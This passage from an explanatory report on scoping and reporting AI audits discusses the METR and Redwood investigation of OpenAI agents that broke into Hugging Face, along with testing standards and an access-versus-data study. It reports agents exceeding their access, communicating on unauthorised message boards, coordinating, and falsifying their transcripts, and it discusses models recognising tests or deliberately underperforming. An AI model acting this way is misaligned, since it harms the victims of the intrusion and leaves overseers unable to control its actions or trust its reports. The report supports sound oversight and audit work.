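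Exclusions need their own entry because readers otherwise can't tell whether the auditor checked a topic and found nothing wrong or never looked. If a report doesn't mention children's doses, for example, readers will probably assume that the auditor checked them and found nothing wrong. The reason for an exclusion is worth giving too, because a topic that the developer refused to open should worry readers more than one that the auditor had no time for, even though both leave the same gap in the evidence. No auditor can list everything it didn't do, and a very long list would bury the important entries. A workable rule is to name any omitted topic that a reasonable reader would expect the audit to cover.

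The statement should also identify who set each limit. Readers tend to assume that the auditor looked where problems were most likely. If the developer chose where the auditor looked, an absence of bad findings is weaker evidence, because the developer may know where the problems are and steer the auditor away from them. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers who grant access to non-public information can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of an assessment, and want auditors to be free to adjust the scope as problems emerge.

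Finally, findings go out of date. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors publish the conditions under which their findings hold, and that findings lapse automatically when an important condition fails. Without such conditions, some readers will treat a finding as permanent and others will discard it at the first software update. The conditions should be observable events. If findings hold "until the system changes materially", people will argue about what "materially" means, but they can agree on whether the developer has replaced the underlying model. But a hospital can't see what runs on the developer's servers, so that condition is of little use unless the developer promises to announce the change. Some findings also last longer than others. A judgement about how a company makes safety decisions may hold for a year, while one about its filter settings may be out of date within a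 month.

### The METR and Redwood investigation of August 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outside researchers examine what the agents had done: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of the investigation in enough detail to compare them with each item above.

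The object of their investigation was the behaviour of the agents in one incident, which is narrower than a model, a product or a company. On July 29 they agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions:

1. Which models took part in the attack between June 26 and July 13, and did OpenAI use them internally, only test them, or not intend some of them for production?
2. What prompts and instructions did the agents receive?
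3. What were the agents' key actions, and in what order?
4. How did the agents reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did the agents actively conceal what they were doing?
6. Did separate instances of the models collaborate significantly, and if so, how?
7. Did the nature of the test contribute to the misbehaviour?

The first six closely resemble questions that METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR also wanted investigators to ask whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, whether particular training runs had caused the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned remedies would work. The August investigation did not cover these questions. It also left out the effectiveness of OpenAI's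 safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the quality of OpenAI's own inquiry, and whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern. Readers will therefore find only part of the answer to whether it could happen again.

OpenAI set the start and end dates of the period. It told the investigators that it chose June 26 as the start because a model first gained administrator access to an internal software repository that day, and July 13 as the end because that was the day of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. The transcripts supported the end date, but checking the start date was out of scope. Although the agreed period began on June 26, virtually all of the evidence came from July 7 or later, and the investigators saw only one transcript from before July 6. For the days in between, they relied on OpenAI's assurance that they were missing no critical steps.

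Two accounts soon conflated the agreed period with the period the evidence covered. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, wrote that OpenAI had asked the investigators to look only at July 7 to 13. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title as the full report, also gave those dates as the period OpenAI had defined. Readers of either account wouldn't know that eleven earlier days were officially in scope but hardly examined.

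The July 13 end date had larger consequences. At a security conference on August 5, OpenAI staff disclosed that agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May, and that the compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure had continued after July 13. The investigators began their second visit that day, but what the staff disclosed stayed out of scope. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* cites OpenAI's own report that agents gained full administrator access to a research cluster between July 13 and 19, and concludes that the public doesn't know what happened next. Ending on July 13 was reasonable for a study of the attack on Hugging Face, but it left out events that readers would need to judge how far OpenAI had lost control of its agents.

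### Six days on site

The investigators originally planned to spend two days at OpenAI, July 30 and 31. They began with about 80 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and reasoning, and about 150,000 entries from a message board that the agents had improvised. When they asked for more, OpenAI provided about 200 more transcripts and the full set of about 1.2 million message board entries, which arrived late on the last day. They warned in their first draft that they couldn't draw confident conclusions.

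OpenAI invited them back for a second visit on August 5 and 6. There it told them that it had selected the transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion. Their own analysis suggested that the set contained only a minority of the relevant activity, and OpenAI repeated the analysis and put the share at roughly 30%. For a third visit, on August 15 and 16, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts found with a simple search for agents that used the main message board. Some of these were duplicates, and the total came to about 1,300.

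To check how complete this larger set was, the investigators picked 100 messages at random from the board and tried to find who wrote them. They traced 93 to a specific action in a transcript and another six to an agent in the set, leaving one unexplained. They estimated that the agents in their set produced "well over 95%" of the board's activity, but that they had records of only a little over 90% of it because many transcripts had gaps. One miss in 100 is compatible with a true miss rate of about 5%, so "well over 95%" may be slightly too high. The check could not detect agents that never used this board. The investigators searched separately for communication elsewhere and judged it a small minority.

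The history of the data belongs in the scope statement. A report written after the second visit could truthfully have cited 285 transcripts, which sounds thorough, while covering less than a third of the activity. The investigators substantially revised their account after each visit, and they learned only on the third that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts.

They never gained access to the main model. About 95% of the agents involved were instances of what OpenAI called a "highly-persistent internal model", a research model that it didn't intend for production. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted this model after the incident and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. METR had earlier proposed that it be able to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour. Transcripts show what a model did, but not what it would have done under other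 conditions. This is a particular problem for the seventh question, whether the test contributed to the misbehaviour, because the obvious way to answer it is to run the model on a different test.

The other agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is also a public product. OpenAI had turned off the model's cybersecurity filters for the test, so the findings don't show how the public version would behave.

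There was far too much text for three people to read; Semafor compared the transcripts alone to about 10,000 novels. Wijk and colleagues therefore delegated most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation. They caught these agents making mistakes and uncritically adopting the perspective of the agents in the transcripts, and they couldn't rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had deliberately misled them. They ran twelve searches across the full set of transcripts but report that they had no time to take in much of the analysis from three of the searches. These are also exclusions, though they resulted from lack of time rather than any agreement with OpenAI.

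METR took no payment from OpenAI, but the investigators accepted free use of its models, which they valued at roughly $400,000. Both sides agreed at the outset that the investigators could publish the general scope and terms of their work, and that OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. At the top of the report, the investigators state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes it. OpenAI also commented on drafts, and the investigators changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. They didn't see OpenAI's own report before both reports came out on August 26, and they didn't check its claims.

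### Should it be called independent?

Critics objected that an investigation on these terms shouldn't be called independent. OpenAI had set the dates, agreed to the questions, supplied the data and kept the power to delete passages. If it disliked the result, it could choose not to invite METR or Redwood next time. Some critics wanted the kind of access and editorial freedom that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates plane crashes. Much of the anger was directed at OpenAI, and even some harsh critics thought the researchers had done good work within their limits.

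The investigators concede part of this, writing that METR's work depends on strong relationships with companies and that they knew their report might discourage developers from bringing in outsiders after future incidents. These concerns affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. They still stand by their conclusions on the seven questions and consider the investigation a strong precedent. In their favour, OpenAI twice gave them more time and data when they pointed out gaps. METR had also said before the investigation that a full inquiry might take weeks or months, and that a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

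The critics seem to be right about the scope. An auditor who could adjust the scope, as Brundage and colleagues recommend, might have followed the agents past July 13 after OpenAI disclosed that there was something to follow. The answers themselves are easier to defend as independent, because the investigators took no fee, tested whether OpenAI's data was complete, and published their doubts about it. A more accurate description would have been "independent answers to seven questions agreed on with OpenAI". Nearly every criticism also relies on facts that the investigators disclosed about their own terms, so a vaguer scope statement would probably have drawn fewer objections.

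### An example of a scope statement

The statement below is for an invented audit of the medicine chatbot, here called DoseGuide and made by an invented company, Corvane. A parent who reads it will know not to rely on the audit for a child's dose.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Object | DoseGuide, a web chatbot that answers patients' questions about their medicines. The auditor did not assess the underlying model separately, or Corvane as a company. |
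| Version and configuration | DoseGuide 2.3, with its standard instructions, the medicines database of October 1, 2026, and all safety filters on. |
| Dates | The auditor tested DoseGuide from October 12 to 23, 2026, and read complaints that Corvane received from July 1 to September 30. |
| Questions | Are at least 98% of its answers about adult doses correct? Can pharmacists get it to give dangerous advice in two days of trying? Do the complaints reveal errors that the tests missed? |
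| Risks covered | Wrong or dangerous advice, whether accidental or deliberately provoked. |
| Exclusions | Children's doses, because Corvane declined to include them. Languages other than English, because the auditor lacked time. Data security and the effects of long-term reliance on the chatbot, because the contract did not cover them. |
| Who set the limits | Corvane chose the version and the contract terms. The auditor wrote the test questions, chose the pharmacists and asked to include children's doses. |
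| When the findings lapse | When Corvane changes the underlying model, the instructions or the filters, or on October 31, 2027, whichever comes first. The result on adult doses also lapses when Corvane replaces the medicines database. Corvane has agreed to announce any of these changes on its website within five working days. |

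## Reporting the tests, benchmarks and scoring

A scope statement covers what the auditor examined. For another auditor to repeat the work, the report also has to record which tests the auditor ran and how, who marked the answers, and how the marks led to the conclusion. This needn't take much space. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) wrote sample entries for the checklist in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, their proposed standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities, and found that a few sentences were often enough.

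### What to record

The record should begin by explaining why the test is relevant to the audit's question. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to define what they want to measure, and what they are leaving out, before they choose a benchmark. (The Network's ten members include the US, the UK and the European Union.) A multiple-choice pharmacology exam, for instance, only partly resembles the medicine chatbot's job, because patients type questions in their own words. An auditor may still use the exam but has to argue that it is relevant. The auditor should also say how much a score could prove, since failing an easy exam would be strong evidence against the chatbot but passing it would be only weak evidence in its favor.

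The report then needs the benchmark's version, the number of questions, how the auditor chose them if it used only some, and the answer format. The answer format is easy to overlook. In the Virology Capabilities Test, made by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, models troubleshoot laboratory protocols. For its report on o3, OpenAI used a version with one correct option per question, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares this with the version SecureBio recommends, in which the model has to pick out every correct option. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Anyone who saw only the 59% scores would have thought o3 was no better at virology than o1. OpenAI did state its format, and SecureBio published its recommendation only afterwards.

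Auditors should also report the settings that section two showed can change a score: the wording of the prompts, the scaffold and tools, the number of attempts and how the auditor combined them, and the limits on time and computing power. The International Network wants evaluators to mark every model's answers in the same way, but accepts that prompts may differ between models when the aim is to find the best each can do. Evaluators who adjust the prompts as they go should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the score. Otherwise readers see only the final prompt and can't tell how many versions the auditor tried before it.

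If people marked the answers, readers need to know the markers' qualifications, how many marked each answer, whether they knew which answers came from a machine, and how often they agreed. If a language model marked them, the report should name the model, give its instructions and compare its marks with those of human experts on a sample. McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that models mark answers from their own model family more generously. Reporting wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers separately also helps, because the first raise the score and the second lower it.

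A benchmark's answer key can be wrong. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes tests of whether AI agents can predict when they are likely to fail. On a customer-service benchmark with mistakes in its key, some agents looked overconfident because they had expressed high confidence in correct answers that the key marked wrong. When the researchers kept only tasks with verified answers, nearly every agent's result improved.

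A score also needs a point of comparison, usually human performance. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared its chemistry and biology scores only with those of earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, they found that Gemini had beaten the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest. On one of the six, however, the experts had taken a harder version than the model. A report that includes a human baseline should therefore state who took the test, how the auditor recruited them, how much time and help they had, and whether they took the same version as the model.

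A confidence interval is the usual minimum for reporting uncertainty. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a Canadian government guide from ISED, recommends one for almost every evaluation. The interval usually describes how the model would do on other questions of the same kind. If the auditor cares only about the questions in the test, the uncertainty is narrower and comes from the randomness of the model's answers. The auditor should state in the report which kind of uncertainty the interval describes. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls performance on the wider set of similar questions "generalized accuracy". It has published statistical methods for estimating this and tried them on 22 models.

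Repeated runs show whether an agent fails the same tasks each time, which a single interval can't show. The Princeton researchers ran each task five times because an agent that always fails the same 30% of tasks is easier to work around than one that fails a different 30% each time. Auditors should also report how many runs crashed, timed out, or involved refusals or cheating, and how they scored those runs.

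The last item to report is the rule that turns scores into a conclusion. In McCaslin and colleagues' sample report, a developer raises a model's risk level if at least three of five conditions hold. These include the model beating the average expert on two or more benchmarks and improving novices' performance by at least 30 percentage points. Many auditors will prefer to weigh the evidence case by case, but they can still say which tests counted most and what results would have changed their minds.

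### One result, reported twice

In the invented audit of DoseGuide, the medicine chatbot, the auditor tested whether at least 98% of its answers about adult doses were correct. If the auditor reported only that DoseGuide answered 98.4% of these questions correctly, a hospital group would conclude that it had passed. The table gives the full record of the test.

| Item | Record |
|---|---|
| Relevance | Patients ask about doses in their own words, so the test uses free-text questions. It does not include follow-up questions. |
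| Questions | 1,000 new questions, which two pharmacists based on calls to a medicines helpline. The auditor used them all. |
| Conditions | The public website, with no added instructions. One attempt per question and a limit of 60 seconds. |
| Failed runs | Eleven questions timed out. The auditor asked each of them once more and counted the second answer. |
| Marking | A language model compared each answer with the agreed one and accepted 984. Pharmacists rechecked the 16 rejected answers and a random 200 of the accepted ones. They agreed with every rejection, but found that 3 of the 200 accepted answers were wrong. |
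| Human baseline | Six other pharmacists, with the same medicine leaflets and two minutes per question, averaged 97% on a random 200 of the questions. |
| Uncertainty | The choice of questions adds about 0.8 percentage points either way, before any allowance for marking errors. |
| Rule | DoseGuide meets the criterion only if the whole 95% interval, corrected for marking errors, is at or above 98%. The auditor fixed this rule before testing began. |
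| Signs that the system recognised the test | Two answers mentioned an exam. The auditor could not see the model's reasoning. |

The marking errors change the result. If 1.5% of the accepted answers were wrong, about 15 of the 984 were, and the true score is about 96.9%. The 1.5% comes from only three errors in a sample of 200, so the real rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 4.3%. That puts the score on these questions between about 94% and 98%, so under the auditor's rule DoseGuide has not met the criterion.

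The hospital group can now also draw conclusions that it couldn't have drawn from the single sentence. DoseGuide seems about as accurate as a pharmacist in a hurry, which may matter more to the group than the 98% threshold. The group might also ask whether 98% is the right threshold, given that pharmacists miss it. And it knows it could settle most of the doubt by paying pharmacists to mark the other 784 accepted answers.

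### STREAM

An auditor can use an existing format for such a record. The most detailed is STREAM ("A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports"). Version 1, from August 2025, still seems to be current. It covers benchmarks that test whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, though McCaslin and colleagues think it could easily be extended to other risks. They consulted 23 experts from governments, AI companies, universities and civil society.

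The standard has 28 criteria in six groups: the threat the test relates to, the construction and marking of the test, elicitation, results, baselines, and interpretation. A report gets half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum requirement and a full point for meeting its fuller one. For uncertainty, the minimum is a confidence interval or similar measure, and full credit also requires the number of runs. All the information has to be in one document, so a developer's report gets no credit for experts' scores that appear only in the paper that introduced the benchmark.

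STREAM's most distinctive contribution is its group of items on interpretation. A developer has to report what it concluded about the model's risk, what evidence would have changed that conclusion, how long its staff had to consider the results before release, and whether they disagreed. An auditor could use nearly all of these items unchanged. But the standard covers only the quality of the reporting, so a developer could get full marks for clearly reporting a poor test.

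Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025 and among the most detailed of their time. For its best-documented test, the o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria, the Opus 4 report 11 of 23, and the Gemini report at most 5 of 19. None of the three gave an example question, a full account of elicitation or a concrete statement of what would have changed the conclusion. Between them, though, the reports at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria in the comparison, so developers could improve a good deal by copying each other.

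There is little evidence that different people would score a report the same way. McCaslin and colleagues had five people apply a draft of STREAM to two reports, then used their comments to clarify the wording. In the later study, two analysts scored most of the evaluations separately and settled their differences in meetings with a third, occasionally by majority vote. They don't report how often they had agreed before the meetings, although STREAM requires evaluators to publish that kind of figure for human graders. They acknowledge that reasonable people could disagree with some of their scores. All three analysts had also helped write STREAM, so a trial with outsiders would be more informative.

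### EvalCards and NIST AI 800-2

STREAM suits a specialist who wants to scrutinise one test. Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025), in *EvalCards*, proposed something much shorter, a summary of a model's evaluations that would appear wherever people obtain the model. They wanted the cards to be "easy to write", "easy to understand" and "hard to miss". (*Evaluation Cards*, by Reuel and colleagues, is a different project.)

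An EvalCard lists the types of input and output tested, the languages tested, and the results for capabilities and safety. Each result appears with its benchmark, metric and prompting style. Listing the languages is useful because developers often advertise support for languages they haven't tested. The first version came out in November 2025. In the revised version, current as of October 2026, Dhar and colleagues draw on a review of 68 papers and add a row for external risk assessments, with a link to each report. They also want every card to come with a procedure for challenging its claims.

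Filling in the cards exposed gaps in what developers publish. The sample card for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model from Alibaba, lists scores on 11 benchmarks but no metric for six of them, and its safety section is empty. The card for another open model, OLMo 2, lists a safety score of 80.6 with no metric.

The sample cards have no fields for the number of questions, the grader's errors or the uncertainty, so an auditor could use one as a cover sheet for the full record but not as a replacement for it. Dhar and colleagues call the format preliminary and recommend studies with its intended readers. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether two people would fill in the card the same way for the same model.

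NIST's guidance is more about running the test well. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft, AI 800-2, on January 30, 2026, and invited comments until March 31. No final version seems to have appeared by early December, so anyone citing AI 800-2 is citing a voluntary draft. The draft is mainly for technical staff, and its three parts cover setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results.

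The draft covers finding bugs in an evaluation and separating the sources of statistical variation in more detail than the other two formats. NIST suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for individual questions as well as totals, and lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. It also wants evaluators to qualify their claims. The Princeton researchers go further and consider transcripts essential for judging an agent's safety. When they checked transcripts from the customer-service benchmark, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, which could not be seen in the final scores.

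In July the International Network published its own guidance for outside evaluators, which builds on NIST's draft. It covers elicitation in more detail than the draft but excludes red-teaming, human studies and the interpretation of results. As with EvalCards, neither document appears to have been tested for consistency. An auditor could reasonably follow the NIST draft to run a test, use STREAM to write it up and put an EvalCard at the front of the report.

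### Fixing the plan in advance

A complete record of one test can still mislead if the auditor ran several and published only the most convenient. Suppose a model has a true success rate of 70% on each of five benchmarks with 200 questions each. The five scores will vary by chance, and the highest will average about 74%. A developer advertising its model's skill could publish only that score, while one that wanted its model to look harmless could publish only the lowest of several scores on dangerous tasks. Either report could follow every format above and contain no false statements.

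The best remedy is to write down the plan before running the tests and store it where nobody can change it unnoticed, as researchers in medicine and the social sciences already do. The plan should name the tests and their versions, the main score for each, the number of attempts, the grounds for excluding a run and the rule for reaching a conclusion. The final report should then account for every planned test, including any that the auditor dropped, and mark anything added later. McCaslin and colleagues allow evaluators to change an interpretation in light of new information, provided that they disclose the change.

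Elicitation is hard to specify in a fixed plan, because nobody knows in advance which prompt will work best on a new model. An auditor can try out prompts on one batch of questions, then freeze the prompts and run the remaining questions. This also guards against elicitation fitted so closely to the test questions that it overstates what the model can do, a problem the International Network warns about.

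Publishing the plan in advance also lets the developer prepare for the tests. The auditor can instead give the plan to a trusted third party, such as a government AI institute, and publish it with the results. It should also publish the date it first had access to the system, since a plan is a weak safeguard if the auditor wrote it after a week of private trial runs.

Developers may object that they weigh evidence as a whole and can't reduce it to thresholds. Reed and colleagues accept this and propose a looser commitment, in which the developer publishes in advance which results would suggest a higher level of risk but remains free to reach another conclusion. This seems a sensible compromise, because readers will know to ask for an explanation if those results occur and the developer's conclusion doesn't change.

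### Open and secret test questions

The most serious objection to full disclosure is that it can ruin the test. If published questions end up in the training data, a model may score well because it was trained on the answers. This problem, called contamination, can happen without any dishonesty. Some publishers include a "canary string", a unique run of characters that helps developers filter the test out of their training data and helps others detect whether they did. But ISED warns in its guide that it is hard to keep anything public out of training sets.

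Developers can also learn from a test without copying it, for example by using published questions to generate thousands of similar ones and training on those. Even if the questions stay secret, a developer who knows the format and scoring can tune a model to them. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, NIST discussed this in an August 2026 draft on testing AI as an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one when it becomes a target.

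Evaluators can keep the test questions private and publish a description of them instead. ISED's guide recommends this for dangerous material, with the description covering how the evaluators created and validated the questions, and perhaps including some artificial examples. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a programme NIST has begun that tests models on data their developers have not seen, starting with models that handle both images and text.

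Private questions protect the score better than anything else, but readers have to trust whoever holds them. The errors in FrontierMath, whose problems are mostly private, show that this trust can be misplaced. When an auditor tests a model on the developer's own servers, the developer also receives every question, so the auditor should report what the developer agreed to do with them.

Publishing a sample question has few drawbacks by comparison. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 described a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons, but Reed and colleagues couldn't tell from the description whether the questions tested recall of facts or the ability to plan. One example would have helped, with the name of the pathogen removed if necessary. The auditor should say whether the sample is typical, since one hard question can make an easy test look impressive. Readers would still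 be unable to check the answer key from one example.

An auditor can release a benchmark after retiring it, as exam boards do with past papers. Outsiders can then check everything without affecting the scores already published. But if the auditor waits two years to retire the benchmark, people will have relied on the result long before anybody finds the mistakes in it.

An auditor can publish a random portion of the questions and withhold the rest, which gives some protection against contamination and a way to measure it. Suppose a later model scores 90% on 300 published questions and 78% on 300 hidden ones. The 12-point gap is about four times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance and likely to be due to contamination. The 78% is the score to use. A small gap is less informative, because a developer who trained on imitations of the published questions could raise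 both scores. For this reason, ISED's guide concludes that only withholding a large share of the questions substantially reduces the risk, and it notes that evaluators still disagree about how large that share should be.

Whether to publish the test questions depends mostly on whether the auditor will use them again. DoseGuide's auditor wrote 1,000 questions for one audit and could publish them all with the report, then write new ones next year. Writing new questions costs money and makes the two years' results harder to compare. For a benchmark that many auditors share, it seems better to keep most of the questions private, publish a full description and a typical example, let an independent expert check the answer key, and release everything when the benchmark is retired. The risk that models will be trained on the questions is a good reason to withhold them, but it doesn't justify withholding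 the number of questions, the marking errors or the failed runs, which are no use for training a model.

### Whether the model recognised the test

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and cut emissions during them. A model that recognises a test could likewise behave better than it would with real users, or hide an ability that would count against it. This is a bigger worry for tests of conduct than for tests of knowledge, because recognising a chemistry test doesn't give a model the answers, although it could still deliberately do badly.

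Auditors should therefore report how they looked for signs that the model recognised the test, and in what share of runs they found them. They might search the model's written reasoning for mentions of a test, or ask the model afterwards. They should also report whether the model behaved differently in those runs. A difference wouldn't prove that recognition was the cause, because the most artificial scenarios are also the easiest to recognise, and a model may act differently in them for other reasons. Rerunning the same task in a more realistic setting gives better evidence.

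Finding no signs that the model recognised the test is weak evidence that it was unaware, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. If the auditor couldn't see any of the model's reasoning, as with DoseGuide, the accurate entry is "not known".

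## Reporting access, resources and independence

If DoseGuide's auditor had been able to see the model's reasoning, it might have found that the chatbot recognised the test every day for two weeks. An auditor's findings depend on what the developer lets it see and on how much time, data and computing power it has. Who pays the auditor may also affect what it reports. Readers can allow for these influences only if the report describes them.

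### Access levels

An auditor with black-box access can send inputs to a system and read its outputs, much as a customer can. Grey-box access adds some of the numbers behind the output, such as the probability the model gave each possible next word. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its activations (the values it computes while handling an input). Some kinds of access fall outside these three categories, including a version of the model without safety filters, permission to train the model further, internal documents and interviews with staff.

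A finding of no problems is much weaker when the auditor saw only a system's outputs. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, cite an exercise in which a team with a model's weights and training data found its hidden objective, but a team with only black-box access did not. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, cite evidence that output-only testing detects too few risks. Deeper access can also clear a system, for example when internal logs show that an alarming answer came from a broken test tool.

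The number of queries matters too. Suppose an auditor puts 300 randomly chosen patient questions to DoseGuide and sees no dangerous answers. If the true rate of dangerous answers were 1%, the auditor would still see none about 5% of the time, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. The test is good evidence against rates above 1% but provides little evidence about lower ones. In general, a clean result on n random questions is good evidence against rates above roughly 3/n, so 3,000 questions would bring the limit down to 0.1%. At that rate, a service that answers a million questions a month could still give a thousand dangerous answers.

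### What to disclose about access and resources

A report should cover at least these items:

- **Access:** the level, the versions of the system, whether the filters were on, whether the auditor could read the model's reasoning, and whether the developer could watch the tests.
- **Time:** how many people worked on the audit, for how many days, and when their access began and ended.
- **Queries:** how many the auditor sent, and any limit the developer set.
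- **Computing power:** how much the auditor used, and who supplied it.
- **Documents and interviews:** which kinds of document the auditor read, which staff it interviewed, and who selected them.
- **Requests:** everything the auditor asked for, what the developer refused, and the reason it gave.

Auditors should also identify any conclusion that relies on what the developer told them. If Corvane's engineers told the auditor that they check the medicines database every night, readers need to know whether the auditor looked at the records of those checks or relied on the engineers' statement.

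A refusal of access can itself be evidence. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification, which they describe as consistent with established financial auditing standards. They would pair this with a fair process for settling disputes, since a developer may have a good reason to refuse, such as protecting patients' privacy. The report should list all requests because an auditor who expects a refusal may never ask. Without that list, readers can't tell whether a report with no refusals reflects an open developer or an auditor who asked for little.

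### How access, data and computing power trade off

Auditors tend to ask for more access, and developers resist because it might expose trade secrets or personal data. In a study published on November 25, 2026, Goyal, Cen and Ho examined how much access an auditor needs and whether more data or computing power can make up for a lack of it.

Their auditor was a "probe", a small neural network trained to carry out one audit task on another model. They varied the probe's access, data and computing power. Access ran from the audited model's final output, through its raw scores, to its hidden layers (the stages of calculation between input and output), starting with the layer nearest the output and moving deeper. They measured data by the number of queries and computing power by the size of the probe. They trained the probe 64 times for each combination of the three resources, with different random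 choices each time, and tested it on examples that were not used in training.

The first task was a fairness audit. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers (models that sort cases into two classes) on artificial data about two groups, rewarding some for treating the groups differently and penalising others. The probe had to estimate each classifier's fairness gap:

Δ = |average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 2|

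Increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced the average error in the estimated gap by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smallest probes. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries, but deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. Deeper access helped less because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so an auditor mainly needs enough outputs to estimate those averages well.

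The probe's second task was to detect manipulation. A dishonest developer could run a different input from the one the auditor sent and pass off the result as genuine. The researchers simulated this with 1,500 small classifiers, choosing each substitute input so that it reversed the prediction but still looked plausible. They scored the probe by AUROC, the probability that it rates a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect detection.

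A probe given only the yes-or-no predictions scored about 0.5, regardless of its size or the number of queries. On average, access to the raw score added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, the middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. Even with full access, the average was only about 0.7. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, and a larger probe rarely helped.

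In the third task, the probe had to detect lies from four language models with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters, which had either answered honestly or followed an instruction to deceive. Access to one hidden layer raised AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. More data only partly made up for a lack of access to hidden layers. A probe with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers scored 0.90, compared with 0.92 for one with 100 transcripts and one layer, and 0.98 for one with 3,000 transcripts and one layer.

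However, these probes had mostly learned to detect one kind of lie. With full access and the most data, they averaged 0.99 on the kind they were trained on and 0.67 on new kinds, such as a model denying that it knows the answer to a dangerous question. More data or access sometimes worsened the results on new kinds. An auditor who reports that a lie detector found nothing should therefore say which kinds of lies the detector was trained to find.

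The exact figures probably won't carry over to real audits. Two of the tasks used tiny models and artificial data, and the researchers had correct answers to train the probe on, which a real auditor often lacks. They measured computing power by the size of the probe, whereas auditors use much of their computing power to run the audited model. Goyal and colleagues also point out that a better method might achieve more with the same resources. Their broader finding, that the most useful resource depends on the question, is easier to believe because the fairness and manipulation results both have simple explanations.

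If that is right, a report that gives only the access level can make an audit seem more or less reliable than it is. Suppose one fairness audit of a hiring tool has white-box access and 50 applications, and another has black-box access and 20,000. The second is likely to be more accurate, although the first sounds more thorough. But 20,000 yes-or-no answers may be useless for finding out whether the developer has been swapping responses. Readers need to see access, data and computing power together, alongside the question the auditor was trying to answer.

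The same information would help in negotiations. A developer that won't reveal its model's internals could offer more queries instead. An auditor could reasonably accept that offer for a fairness audit but refuse it for a manipulation audit. The right terms may also differ between models. Given only the text of the replies, the lie-detecting probe scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on a model from Mistral.

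### AI Assurance Levels

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) as a shorthand for how much confidence an audit justifies. The levels combine the length of the audit, the auditor's access and the methods used.

| Level | Length and access | What the auditor can detect | What the auditor may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks. Black-box access to several versions, the model's reasoning, and a few internal documents and interviews. | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps between policies and documents. | Abilities that take skilled elicitation, undisclosed systems, and any deliberate concealment. |
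| AAL-2, moderate | Months. Grey-box access, records of decisions, samples of logs, and interviews across departments. | Negligence, cherry-picked results, and gaps between policy and practice. | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample, and sophisticated fraud. |
| AAL-3, high | Several years. White-box access to all models, and authority to examine anything. | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs. | Very sophisticated deception that defeats the monitoring. |
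| AAL-4, very high | Continuous. Several independent teams, tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections. | Deliberate deception, including hidden training runs. | Entirely new ways to cheat, and compromised hardware. |

Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the peak of practice at the time and recommended it as a minimum for frontier AI, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They thought AAL-3 would be very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible without more research. They guessed, with "very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, while AAL-3 and AAL-4 might cost several million dollars a year.

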